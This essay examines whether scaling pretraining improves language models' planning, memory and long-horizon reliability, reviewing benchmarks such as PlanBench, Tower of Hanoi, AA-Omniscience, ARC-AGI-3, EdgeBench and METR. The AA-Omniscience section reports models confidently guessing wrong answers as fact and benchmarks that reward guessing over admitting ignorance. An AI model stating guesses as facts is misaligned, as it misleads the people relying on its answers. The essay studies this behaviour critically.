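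Blocksworld has appeared in AI research for decades, so a model may have read many solved examples. PlanBench therefore includes versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the usual names. Picking up a block might become "attacking" an object, but the rules stay the same. A conventional planning program does equally well with the new names because it doesn't use the words' meanings. If a language model does much worse after the renaming, it was getting help from familiar words. That doesn't prove it was only recalling solutions, since strange names could also make the rules harder to follow.

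### From GPT-3 to o1

The first tests covered a GPT-3 model and GPT-4, and both performed poorly. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported the changes after two years of retesting on 600 problems with three to five blocks. These results are for prompts without a worked example.

| System | Usual names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0.2% |
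| Llama 3 70B | 34.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward, a planning program | 100% | 100% |

The two Llama models give a rough idea of what size contributed, although they belong to different releases, so size wasn't the only difference. The larger one has nearly six times as many parameters and solved almost twice as many ordinary problems, but it still solved almost none of the renamed ones. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the misleading words back, GPT-4 got only 10% right. Kambhampati's group concluded that ordinary language models retrieve approximate answers and do not plan. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) found similar weakness in a wider range of models. It tested 20 of them, and the best produced a valid plan for 17% of the problems.

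The reasoning model o1-preview was the first to do well on renamed problems. It still solved 37.3% when random strings replaced all the names, while earlier models had solved none. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports the same pattern in a second domain, Logistics. But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of larger Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it problems with impossible goals, it correctly labelled 27% of them as impossible and wrote a full but incorrect plan for 54%.

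### What collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down completely once a problem is complex enough. They used puzzles whose size they could increase gradually, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Reasoning models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to about zero by ten disks. Near that point, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left. Giving them the complete solution procedure didn't help.

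Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models' failures came partly from the experiment's design. The models had to list every move within 64,000 tokens, and some wrote that they were cutting the list short to save space. They did much better when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves. In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, the versions with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three have no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for not solving them.

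The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but the one about length holds only for the largest towers. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens if each move takes ten. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which fits easily within the limit. Writing the program is also weak evidence of planning, because many textbooks contain it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves a few at a time. When tested only on solvable versions of River Crossing, however, they solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

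The finding that holds up is narrower than the original title suggests. The reasoning models of early 2025 failed on some puzzles whose solutions were well within their output limits. They also failed when they were given the procedure and didn't need to find a plan, which is why some researchers attribute the collapse to errors in carrying out the steps.

### Language models against planning programs

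Later models did much better on long plans. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains and later added results for a model from 2026. These problems are far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The language models had one attempt at each problem and no tools, while the planning programs had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory.

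| System | Solved with usual names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator taking passengers to their floors. That is longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, so not all models fail at that length, although carrying passengers one after another is repetitive.

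Recall explains little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Its chain of thought shows that it often recognised a domain from its structure even when every name had been replaced, as with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and in those it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with the usual ones.

GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the planning problems, and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement to GPT-5's training for reasoning, which fits the nearly flat losses of OpenAI's base models over those years. This is good evidence that language models didn't need more pretraining to plan competently on this kind of problem. The experiment can't show whether the same reasoning training would have worked on a much weaker base model.

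The results vary a lot by domain. In Spanner, which involves collecting tools to tighten nuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems and the best planning program solved 38. Gemini solved fewer problems than the best program in Sokoban, where one careless push can permanently trap a box (15 against 22), and in Rovers, which requires coordinating several vehicles (16 against 34). In Blocksworld, Gemini's chain of thought often shows it avoiding search by putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch. A model can therefore solve very large problems without looking far ahead if it finds a simple strategy that works for the whole domain.

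### Two abilities that respond differently to scale

*ACPBench* (2024) divided planning into seven kinds of question to see which parts are difficult for models. A harder successor has eight kinds and requires the model to produce its own answers. In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues at Monash University used that successor in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* to test whether planning is a single ability. They gave its 1,040 questions to 11 open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered directly, with a chain of thought, or with a harness that let it keep notes in files.

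They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. In the version that they preferred, a model with abilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ answers a question with difficulties $b_1$ and $b_2$ correctly with probability

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

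where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two parts multiply, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If the parts are 0.95 and 0.10, the model succeeds 9.5% of the time, and perfecting the stronger part would raise that only to 10%.

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. It covers whether an action is possible now and what it would change, such as which blocks are clear once the yellow block is on the table. They call the second structural enumeration, which covers what could ever happen and what every successful plan must include. In the PlanBench example, it would mean recognizing that any successful plan must clear the orange block at some point.

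| Change | Effect on operational reasoning | Effect on structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Chain of thought instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Harness with notes instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

If this pattern held at every model size, neither larger models nor longer reasoning would fix an important part of planning. But the evidence for a ceiling is weaker than the coefficients suggest. The version with two abilities predicted held-out answers only modestly better than the version with one (86.1% correct versus 84.7%). Some structural questions can't show which models are improving, because nearly every model failed them. For example, the models averaged about 3% on questions about whether an action could ever become possible. The largest models tested were also far smaller than the ones that rivalled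 planning programs.

In a follow-up experiment on questions about which situations can arise, Qwen3.5-27B got 56.9% right with a chain of thought and 70.0% when the prompt included a complete list of the possible situations. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it got only 35.4%, mostly because it translated the problem into code incorrectly. Across all the questions, whenever its program produced a correct list, its final answer was right. A harness that supplied a reliable planning program could therefore help, but the model would still have to describe the problem correctly to that program.

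### Looking ahead without writing anything down

All the strong planning results so far come from models that wrote out their reasoning. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) measured how far models can look ahead when they have to answer immediately. The test uses a star-shaped network of numbered points with several branches of equal length. The model gets the links in shuffled order, along with the centre and the end of one branch, and must name the first point on the way from the centre to that end.

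Suppose the links are 1–5, 9–2, 7–5, 4–9, 7–2 and 8–1, and the model has to get from 7, at the centre, to 4. It could go first to 2 or 5, and the links at 7 don't show which is right. It has to trace the route back from 4 to 9 and then to 2, so the correct first step is 2. This network has two branches and a depth of three, which is the number of links from the centre to the end of a branch. The trace gets longer as depth increases, and each extra branch adds another possible wrong turn.

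Xu and colleagues scale accuracy so that 0 matches random guessing among the branches and 1 is perfect. They credit a model with a given depth if it clearly beats guessing for at least one number of branches. With no examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B reached a depth of three and GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, reached five. Adding a few solved examples raised GPT-5.4's limit to seven. Because these limits can rest on a single number of branches, averaging the scores over networks with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches is more informative.

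| Model | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 with a few examples | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Stronger models became much more reliable at depths that weaker ones could barely manage, an improvement that is not visible in a single maximum depth. GPT-5.4's limit of five is also partly due to the strict threshold. At depth six it averaged 0.19 over 500 trials, a score that guessing would almost never reach. Even so, depth grew slowly, with GPT-5.4 gaining only one level over GPT-4o by the official measure. Without examples, its scores were close to guessing again at depths seven and eight.

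The team then trained models on the task, one depth at a time, rewarding only the final answer. A tiny transformer with 1.6 million parameters and no pretraining learned depth three but failed with ten branches. Qwen2.5-7B solved ten branches perfectly but got no deeper than three. Qwen3-32B, with 20,000 times as many parameters as the tiny model, reached depth five, as did GPT-4o. Scale helped far more with breadth than with depth. Models failed on a network of 13 points with two long branches but solved much larger networks with short branches, so the number of points wasn't the obstacle.

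This is close to a direct test of the strict question, because it rules out written steps, offers no local clue that could replace looking ahead, and uses Qwen models straight from pretraining. The comparison between OpenAI's models is weaker evidence about pretraining because both models had post-training. Their base models also may not have differed much, since OpenAI's pretraining loss had only recently begun to fall again. Running the same test on the later base models, which have much lower losses, would show more about what pretraining contributes.

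The models seem to be limited by the difficulty of discovering the method, not by their architecture. Models trained at depth five could solve problems at depth eight, although models trained directly at depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite experiments in which small transformers learned to look ahead at least 15 steps because their training mixed easy and hard problems. A model that always fails gets no useful signal from training that rewards only a complete trace, as in RL. Ordinary text contains both easy and hard problems, so pretraining might in principle provide the right mix, but the results without examples suggest that it has done so only to a small extent.

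Writing out the steps changes the task, as it did with the cups, because the model then has to find only one link at a time. Models that learned to write out the trace solved networks that required looking 20 steps ahead, after only 20 training updates. The ceiling is therefore strong evidence that the answer to the strict question is no, but it has little bearing on the wider question.

### What a model knows before it reaches the rhyme

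Ordinary writing also requires some silent planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Qwen3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. When they suppressed the internal features that represent "accountant", the model became less likely to choose "an", so the anticipated word was influencing the earlier one.

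Planning a whole line of verse was much harder. Steering the larger models towards a different rhyme changed the final word to fit about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the information it holds about later words. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the coming rhyme was easier to read from the internal state of larger models at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did, because it kept drawing on the last word of the previous line.

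Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to reward planning. If a model does not anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", the penalty is small because the training text supplies "an" anyway, whereas in RL the model has to continue from its own mistake. A laboratory could test this explanation by running one base model on the star-shaped networks before and after RL, with written reasoning switched off both times.

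## Memory, from stored facts to learning on the job

An agent can choose a good plan and still fail because it has lost an instruction or never knew a relevant fact. The model's memory is split between its parameters and its context window. Unlike employees, most agents don't carry experience from one task to the next. More pretraining clearly improves a model's recall of facts. Its effect on how well agents use long contexts or learn from experience is harder to establish, because both depend heavily on what the harness (the software that runs the model) keeps.

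### Knowing more and guessing more

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested recall with 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools, and the prompt told them that it was better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. A grading model marked each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers in those groups, the two main measures are

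$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and it declined or partly answered the other 6.

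The table converts published scores into answers per 100 questions. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from *AA-Omniscience*, a results page by Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
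| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 | about 73% |

Hallucination rate describes how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, so a low rate doesn't mean that the model's answers are reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku usually declined when it didn't know, but more than half of the full answers it gave were wrong, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. How a model behaves when it doesn't know matters most when it could have searched for the answer instead.

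Among models with public weights, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. Next-token prediction may explain both results. Suppose the training text includes a page about a 1963 lawsuit over a farm in Arkansas. A larger model has more room to store the name of the county. A model that hasn't stored it can still reduce its loss by spreading probability over several Arkansas counties, because the writer of the page knew the county and named it. When somebody asks about the case, the model gives one of those counties as if it were a fact.

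Spreading probability over many answers is a sign of uncertainty, so post-training can teach a model to decline when no answer is likely. Ordinary benchmarks discourage declining. If a model has a probability $q$ of guessing correctly, guessing earns $q$ points on average and declining earns none, so it should always guess. AA-Omniscience also reports a net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A guess then earns $2q - 1$ points on average, which is better than declining only if $q$ is above one half.

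Between two versions of Google's Gemini, guessing fell sharply while knowledge stayed about the same. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an accuracy of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis, and a hallucination rate of 50%, according to The Decoder. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40 per 100 questions to about 23. More pretraining is an unlikely cause, since it would normally have improved recall too. Nor does a model have to be large to avoid guessing. In September 2026, a model with only a billion parameters had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, so it must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

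Newer models have made it less common for top-ranked models to combine good recall with frequent guessing. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which had dropped questions that were too easy, listed Gemini 4 Argon with a hallucination rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 still had the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies about 22 wrong answers per 100. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its results imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100, so it answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but was wrong about a quarter as often.

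More pretraining gives a model more facts, but whether it admits that it doesn't know something seems to depend mostly on later training. Any fact missing from its training text still has to come from its context.

### Why a million tokens can be hard to use

A model with a context window of a million tokens still has to pick out the parts that matter. In each attention step, it spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier positions in the text, in proportion to the exponential of a relevance score. Suppose one position holds the fact the model needs and scores 10 points higher than all the others. That position gets 69% of the weight among 10,000 tokens, but only 2% among a million.

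To keep its 69%, the important position would need a lead of 14.6 points instead of 10. A model can learn to make such sharp distinctions, and real models can divide the search among many attention steps. But learning this requires suitable training examples, and few documents in a pretraining corpus are a million tokens long. Even fewer have a last page that depends on one sentence near the beginning.

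The best models can now usually find a particular passage in a long text. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a long text contains eight similar passages and the model has to retrieve a particular one. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. But an agent must also recognize when a later instruction cancels an earlier one, and ignore material left in its context from approaches it has abandoned. Its own mistakes also accumulate there, and it may repeat them.

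In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tested agents on tasks that included repairing software, searching the web, answering mathematical questions about long documents and handling customer requests. They gave agents built on five models increasingly large context budgets, which counted everything the agent wrote and every result its tools returned. If an agent tried to finish early, the harness prompted it to keep working until it had used the budget.

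Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though in some cases it fell from the start. When Qwen3-235B searched the web, each increase in its budget from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens brought a statistically significant gain, but the step to 128,000 did not. The team also tried having agents summarise their progress before each turn, and having GPT-5 check their work. GPT-5's advice raised the scores, but the gains still stopped or reversed as the context grew.

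Li and colleagues conclude that a long history eventually overwhelms an agent's reasoning, but their design allows a less worrying explanation for part of the decline. An agent that already has the right answer can't improve it, so if it is told to keep working, it can only keep the answer or make it worse. Each budget also began with a fresh attempt, so an agent might by chance solve a problem with a small budget and fail it with a large one. The experiment shows that agents often can't make good use of extra context, but not how much a long history harms an agent that still has necessary work to do. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were from 2025.

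Irrelevant material may hurt an agent's performance even before it starts work. In another comparison, the harness offered the tools for every kind of task at once, instead of only those for the current task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the mathematical questions fell from 61% to 24%, while GPT-5's stayed at 64%. Some of the harm probably came from choosing the wrong tools rather than from the extra text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got better at web search because it found tools meant for other tasks that gave it more direct access to the information. Since models react so differently to the same extra tools, the problem doesn't look like a fixed property of transformers.

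### Why a deployed model doesn't keep learning

Nothing that happens in a conversation changes a model's parameters. Producing a token only runs the network forwards, whereas training also works backwards through the network to update its parameters. A developer could train the model on every conversation, but the same parameters serve many customers, so something the model learned from one company's invoices might come out in a conversation with a competitor. Giving each customer a separate copy would be expensive, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Training a small add-on for each customer would take less space.

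The updates might also make the model worse. A network that trains on a narrow stream of new examples tends to lose older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers also test a model before they release it, and every update would make those tests less informative about the model customers use.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei and Sutskever, argued in 2025 that this lack of lasting learning is a major obstacle to agents becoming good employees. He thinks people are valuable less for their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements with practice. A language model starts each session with the abilities it had on release. The user can keep rewriting the prompt, but Patel considers this a poor substitute for practice. An agent that had fixed a company's invoicing system ten times would still not have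 learned how that company's code tends to break.

Pachocki says language models have been able to learn continually since GPT-3. In a 2026 interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he says he is "a little confused" by the enthusiasm for continual learning as a separate project. He says GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt was the main reason for scaling later models, and he sees RL as a way to make models learn from their context more efficiently. He agrees that continual learning is the goal and that reaching it will take some new ideas, but he says scaling pretraining and RL has brought the most progress so far, and he expects many further improvements from scale.

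The disagreement is partly about how long the learning has to last. Learning from a prompt works only while the lesson is in the context. Ord guesses that an attempt at one long agentic task takes about a million tokens, so even a very large context window holds roughly one such task, while an employee draws on years of them. Pachocki's position is stronger once a lesson has been saved, because pretraining helps make a model more capable, and a more capable model can get more out of the same notes. But a person or system still has to decide what to put in those notes.

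Developers have several workarounds for this. The agent can keep notes in files, which may last for years but help only if the agent recorded the right thing and later looks for it. After the invoice repair, it might write down that last-day errors came from a date comparison, but not that the tax report used the same function. The harness can also summarise earlier context, a process called compaction, to make room for new work. A summary preserves the main course of a long job but can leave out a detail that matters later, such as the manager's instruction not to touch the customer database.

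Retraining is the only one of these methods that changes the model's parameters. A developer can train the next model on records of successful work, so that the lessons in them no longer take up context. But the next model may be months away, and a lesson has to be useful to customers in general to justify the effort. A company may also refuse to let the developer train on its private records. Its agents then have to rely on files and summaries, however much the developer spends on pretraining.

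### One set of weights, two ways of remembering

ARC-AGI-3 gives an unusually clean measure of what better memory can add. Its small interactive environments come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules by trying actions and seeing what happens. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model under two harnesses.

| Harness | What the model keeps | Score | Cost of the test |
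|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its reasoning from earlier requests, with compaction when the conversation gets long | 99.9% | $19,000 |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the higher score as proof that the model had saturated the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the weights were the same for both scores. Pretraining therefore can't explain the 37-point gap. The better result was also cheaper, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

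OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning and cut off older parts of the conversation as the conversation grew. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, which is summarized when it gets too long. Without that record, GPT-5.6 Sol could see what it had done but not why, and it struggled to learn over time.

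This helps explain why people disagree about which score is right. The standard harness treats every company's models alike, which makes it better for comparing them. The Provider Adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers use, so it better shows what the model can do in practice. Because the two harnesses differ in more than one way, the scores alone don't show how much of the difference in scores came from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction.

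The comparison shows that a failure to learn during a task may be a fault in the harness. A critic who had seen only the lower score could easily have blamed the limits of language models for the third of the test that GPT-6 Astra failed, and a larger base model would have been an expensive way to fix the problem. The comparison doesn't show that pretraining is unimportant for memory, since a harness helps only if the reasoning it preserves is worth keeping, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes.

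### Twelve hours of trial and error

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from ByteDance, measured how much agents improve during a single long run. Its 134 tasks covered science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts' recorded effort averaged 57 hours per task. Agents had at least 12 hours for each task and could submit their work repeatedly to a hidden judge, which returned scores or comments.

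In one task, an agent built on GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100, mostly in jumps. The largest jump came after the agent learned from the judge's feedback that its estimates of the source's velocity and separation were the weakest part, and concentrated on improving them.

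Individual runs were irregular like this one, but the average over all the tasks was smooth. Zhu and colleagues fitted it with the formula

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the best score so far after time $t$, $S_{\max}$ is the level the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half that level, and $\beta$ determines how steep the curve is. If $\beta$ is 1, an agent reaches 50% of its eventual score at $t_{\text{mid}}$, 67% after twice that time, 80% after four times and 89% after eight, so each doubling of the time adds less than the one before.

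They derive the formula from a picture of a task as a network of parts, in which solving one part makes its neighbours easier. If $x$ is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, progress depends both on what it has solved, $x$, and on what remains, $1-x$. They also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required, so that progress follows the logarithm of time:

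$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta x(1-x)$$

Solving this equation gives the fitted curve. The fit is extremely close, with an $R^2$ of 0.998 (1 would be perfect), but this is weaker support for the theory than it sounds. A best score can't fall, and an average of 134 rising curves is bound to be fairly smooth. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390. The formula also predicted the second half of each 12-hour curve from the first 6.5 hours, with a typical error of less than a point. But the average scores rose by only two to five points between the sixth hour and the twelfth, so a large error was unlikely.

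Zhu and colleagues don't expect the law to hold everywhere. It can fail if a task has a bottleneck that blocks everything after it, or if an average mixes tasks that agents learn at very different speeds. $S_{\max}$ describes only the period they measured, not a permanent ceiling. The most useful result for planning a project may be how quickly progress slowed. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the main comparison, averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve, gaining only 0.4 points in the last two hours.

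A rising best score could also be luck, since more attempts give more chances of a good one. To check this, the team ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, either continuously for 12 hours or in six separate two-hour attempts with nothing carried over. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, while the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1. Keeping the earlier work helped, but that work includes half-finished programs, so part of the advantage may come from having time to complete a large job rather than learning to do it better.

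The same study suggests that long contexts can still be useful, despite the Carnegie Mellon results. On 42 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a million-token context window than with a 200,000-token one, and 4.4 points higher after twelve hours. Both versions could keep files and summaries, so these didn't fully replace direct access to earlier work. Unlike the Carnegie Mellon agents, the agents in this study still had plenty of room to improve.

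Newer models also improve faster within a run. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained roughly eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Zhu and colleagues estimate from a wider set of leading models that this learning speed doubles about every three months. This measure may combine learning with ordinary skill, because a better programmer can improve a program more in two hours without learning anything new. Developers also changed their base models, post-training and harnesses over those months, so the trend can't show how much pretraining contributed.

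All of this learning stays in the files and the context. The parameters don't change over the 12 hours, and EdgeBench doesn't test whether experience on one task helps with the next. Without its notes, the agent that spent a day on the gravitational waves would have to rediscover the weak point in its analysis.

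## Long-horizon benchmarks and how each side reads them

A long job draws on reasoning, planning and memory together, and every extra step is another chance to fail. People on both sides of the scaling debate rely on the formula $p^n$ for the probability of completing a job of $n$ steps, where each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the rest. At 99% per step, an agent would complete 37% of jobs with 100 steps and about one in 23,000 jobs with 1,000 steps.

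### Compounding errors and compounding gains

Yann LeCun argued in a 2023 talk, which had a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", that every token is a step that can take an answer off course. Even if the chance of this is small for each token, he argued, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. He therefore thinks the method of generating text has to change.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round. They fixed the success rate $s$ and asked how many steps a model can manage:

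$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall success | Steps at 80% overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% would look trivial on a benchmark of single questions, yet it doubles the length of job the model can complete. To complete jobs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps half the time, a model needs a success rate per step of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so each doubling in length requires a smaller gain than the last. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can give the illusion that progress is slowing.

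The formula doesn't show how much pretraining compute it takes to halve the failure rate, so a sceptic who expects each halving to take 49 to 91 times as much compute could accept everything in the table.

LeCun's version also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. The formula is correct under its assumptions, but an agent that runs its own tests often finds its mistakes. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. The assumption is even less realistic for tokens, because most sentences have many acceptable continuations and a reasoning model can write that its last line was wrong and start again.

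### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning and knowledge. They put a dictionary in the prompt that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "grape" is 25 and "chair" is −7, the right answers are 25 and then 18. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, because the prompt supplies both the instructions and the facts.

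The study tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer immediately. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. By the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having every total right. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have fallen below 50% until the 69th turn.

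Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking as models grew, though each model family had at most four sizes to compare. Combining several answers from a small model did not reproduce the improvement. This is good evidence that scale improves reliability as well as knowledge, and it supports the case for more pretraining even on the strict question of whether pretraining is enough by itself.

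Accuracy also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just old errors carried forward. To find the cause, they rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no mistakes, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of mistakes rose, and larger models were no less affected. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

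Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3's thinking versions were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, but their earlier reasoning is also removed from the conversation between turns, which may help them handle each turn independently. Removing old turns also reduced the problem in ordinary models, so developers could partly fix it in the harness, without RL or a larger model.

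In a second test, the models received many words at once and had to give the final total. The team searched for the longest list that each model could add with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model (2025) | Longest list |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, answering immediately | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
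| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If GPT-5's failure rate was constant, it made about one mistake per 10,000 additions. The comparison between V3 and R1 is more useful for the question about pretraining, because post-training and written reasoning extended the list at least 25-fold. This comparison doesn't show an architectural limit in V3, since a network with a fixed number of layers can in theory compute a long sum.

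The task is much simpler than real work such as repairing software, where an agent can choose among many actions and several plans may succeed. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their test is necessary for long tasks but not sufficient. However, they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of real tasks by how long they take people. It collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score. METR times skilled people doing the tasks, and then an agent attempts them. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

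A horizon of two hours means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent itself may need ten minutes or a day. An employee's work depends on colleagues, unwritten rules and what happened last week, so the agent can't necessarily do half of the work an employee does in two hours.

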